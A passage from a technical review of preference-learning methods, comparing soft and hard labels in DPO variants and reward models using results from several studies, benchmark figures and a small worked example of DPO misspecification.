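Soft labels work slightly better than hard labels when the policy is trained on AI ratings, and substantially better when it is trained on Reddit votes. Hard labels from Reddit votes made the 7-billion-parameter model worse than it was before training. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because human preferences are noisy.

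The two studies differ in tasks, labels and judges, so the cause of the disagreement is uncertain. One especially relevant difference seems to be that Kim and colleagues tuned the constant that sets how soft the labels are, using accuracy on validation data, whereas Furuta and colleagues used PaLM 2's probabilities without adjusting them. A larger constant raises the target margins, much as a lower β lets the policy move further.

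The later evidence is weaker. In *ADPO*, Wang (2025) compared soft and hard labels in 12 artificial settings with different kinds of noise, using networks of at most about 260,000 parameters and measuring the probability they gave to the best of four items. When the loss included a reference policy, as real DPO does, soft labels did better in 9 of the 12 settings, but the average scores were close, at 0.745 for soft labels and 0.730 for hard. Without a reference policy, hard labels did better in 10. Wang reports 7 wins for hard labels, which matches neither set of results, so the paper needs some caution. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) varies the target margin from pair to pair and reports small gains over DPO. The average score on two chat benchmarks rose from 40.7 to 42.0 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and from 19.9 to 21.0 for a 7-billion-parameter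 Mistral model.

None of these experiments tests geometric DPO, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the Plasma Plan comparison with an independent judge. The evidence for geometric DPO's advantage therefore comes from a single team, which used PaLM 2 as both labeler and judge.

Some indirect evidence supports using preference strength as a weight. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which several people rate how strongly they prefer a response, on a scale from 1 to 3. The paper tested whether stronger ratings from the other raters predicted agreement with one person's hidden rating for each pair. The results suggest that the ratings are informative, but not that they are equally spaced or can be used as probabilities. Ratings like these are therefore better suited to weighting a pair than to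 setting its target.

### Which results apply to a separate reward model?

The poor plans from conservative DPO are not a good reason to avoid soft labels in a reward model. Lee and colleagues trained their reward model with the same loss, but a reward model doesn't generate text. The developer later chooses how long to run reinforcement learning and how strongly to penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point, so accurate margins need not keep the policy too close to that point. With a penalty as weak as Anthropic's, excessive caution is the less likely problem.

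The results on predicting preferences should carry over better, because a policy that predicts preferences does the job of a reward model. Kim and colleagues found the same advantage for soft targets as Furuta and colleagues. On RewardBench, soft targets raised the accuracy of the implied rewards from 59.4 to 62.3 percent for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and from 73.0 to 75.6 percent for the larger one. The training data were mostly chat, but the larger model gained most on older preference datasets (58.3 to 67.7) and reasoning (69.0 to 75.0), and it lost some accuracy on safety (73.7 to 71.1). Liu and colleagues had also found that soft labels helped their reward models mainly on unfamiliar data.

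In one of their smaller experiments, Furuta and colleagues trained policies on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs together. This time conservative DPO beat ordinary DPO, scoring 72.7 percent to 71.6 on helpfulness and 72.4 to 70.3 on harmlessness against PaLM 2's responses. Soft labels may help more when preferences conflict, because the margins then determine which preference prevails. That would matter for reward models that learn from several kinds of preference. The differences are small, however, and geometric DPO again did best.

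The geometric loss would also work on a reward model, with the reward margin in place of the implied one. It was used this way in the artificial problem with 100 actions, but nobody seems to have tried it on a reward model for language. It would reduce the influence of weak preferences, but the scores would no longer estimate how strong a preference is, and long training would still inflate them.

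DPO has some faults that a flexible reward model does not. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO overfits noisy labels because it lacks the smoothing that a separate reward model provides, so experiments with DPO may exaggerate the harm from bad hard labels. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes another fault that arises when the policy is too simple to match the true rewards. In its example, three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy has one adjustable number, which can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. With 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and 5 for each other pair, DPO gave the second response, which was the best, a probability of 0.21 and the third, which was the worst, 0.32. With 10 comparisons for each pair,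 the best response got 0.48.

A reward model with a separate score for each response could rank all three correctly in both cases. If a policy cannot do this, soft labels change the outcome by changing how much each comparison counts. In both conservative and geometric DPO, 50 pairs labelled 0.6 have the same total weight at the start of training as 10 pairs with hard labels. In the example, this weighting would help if the over-represented comparisons were weak and do harm if they were strong.
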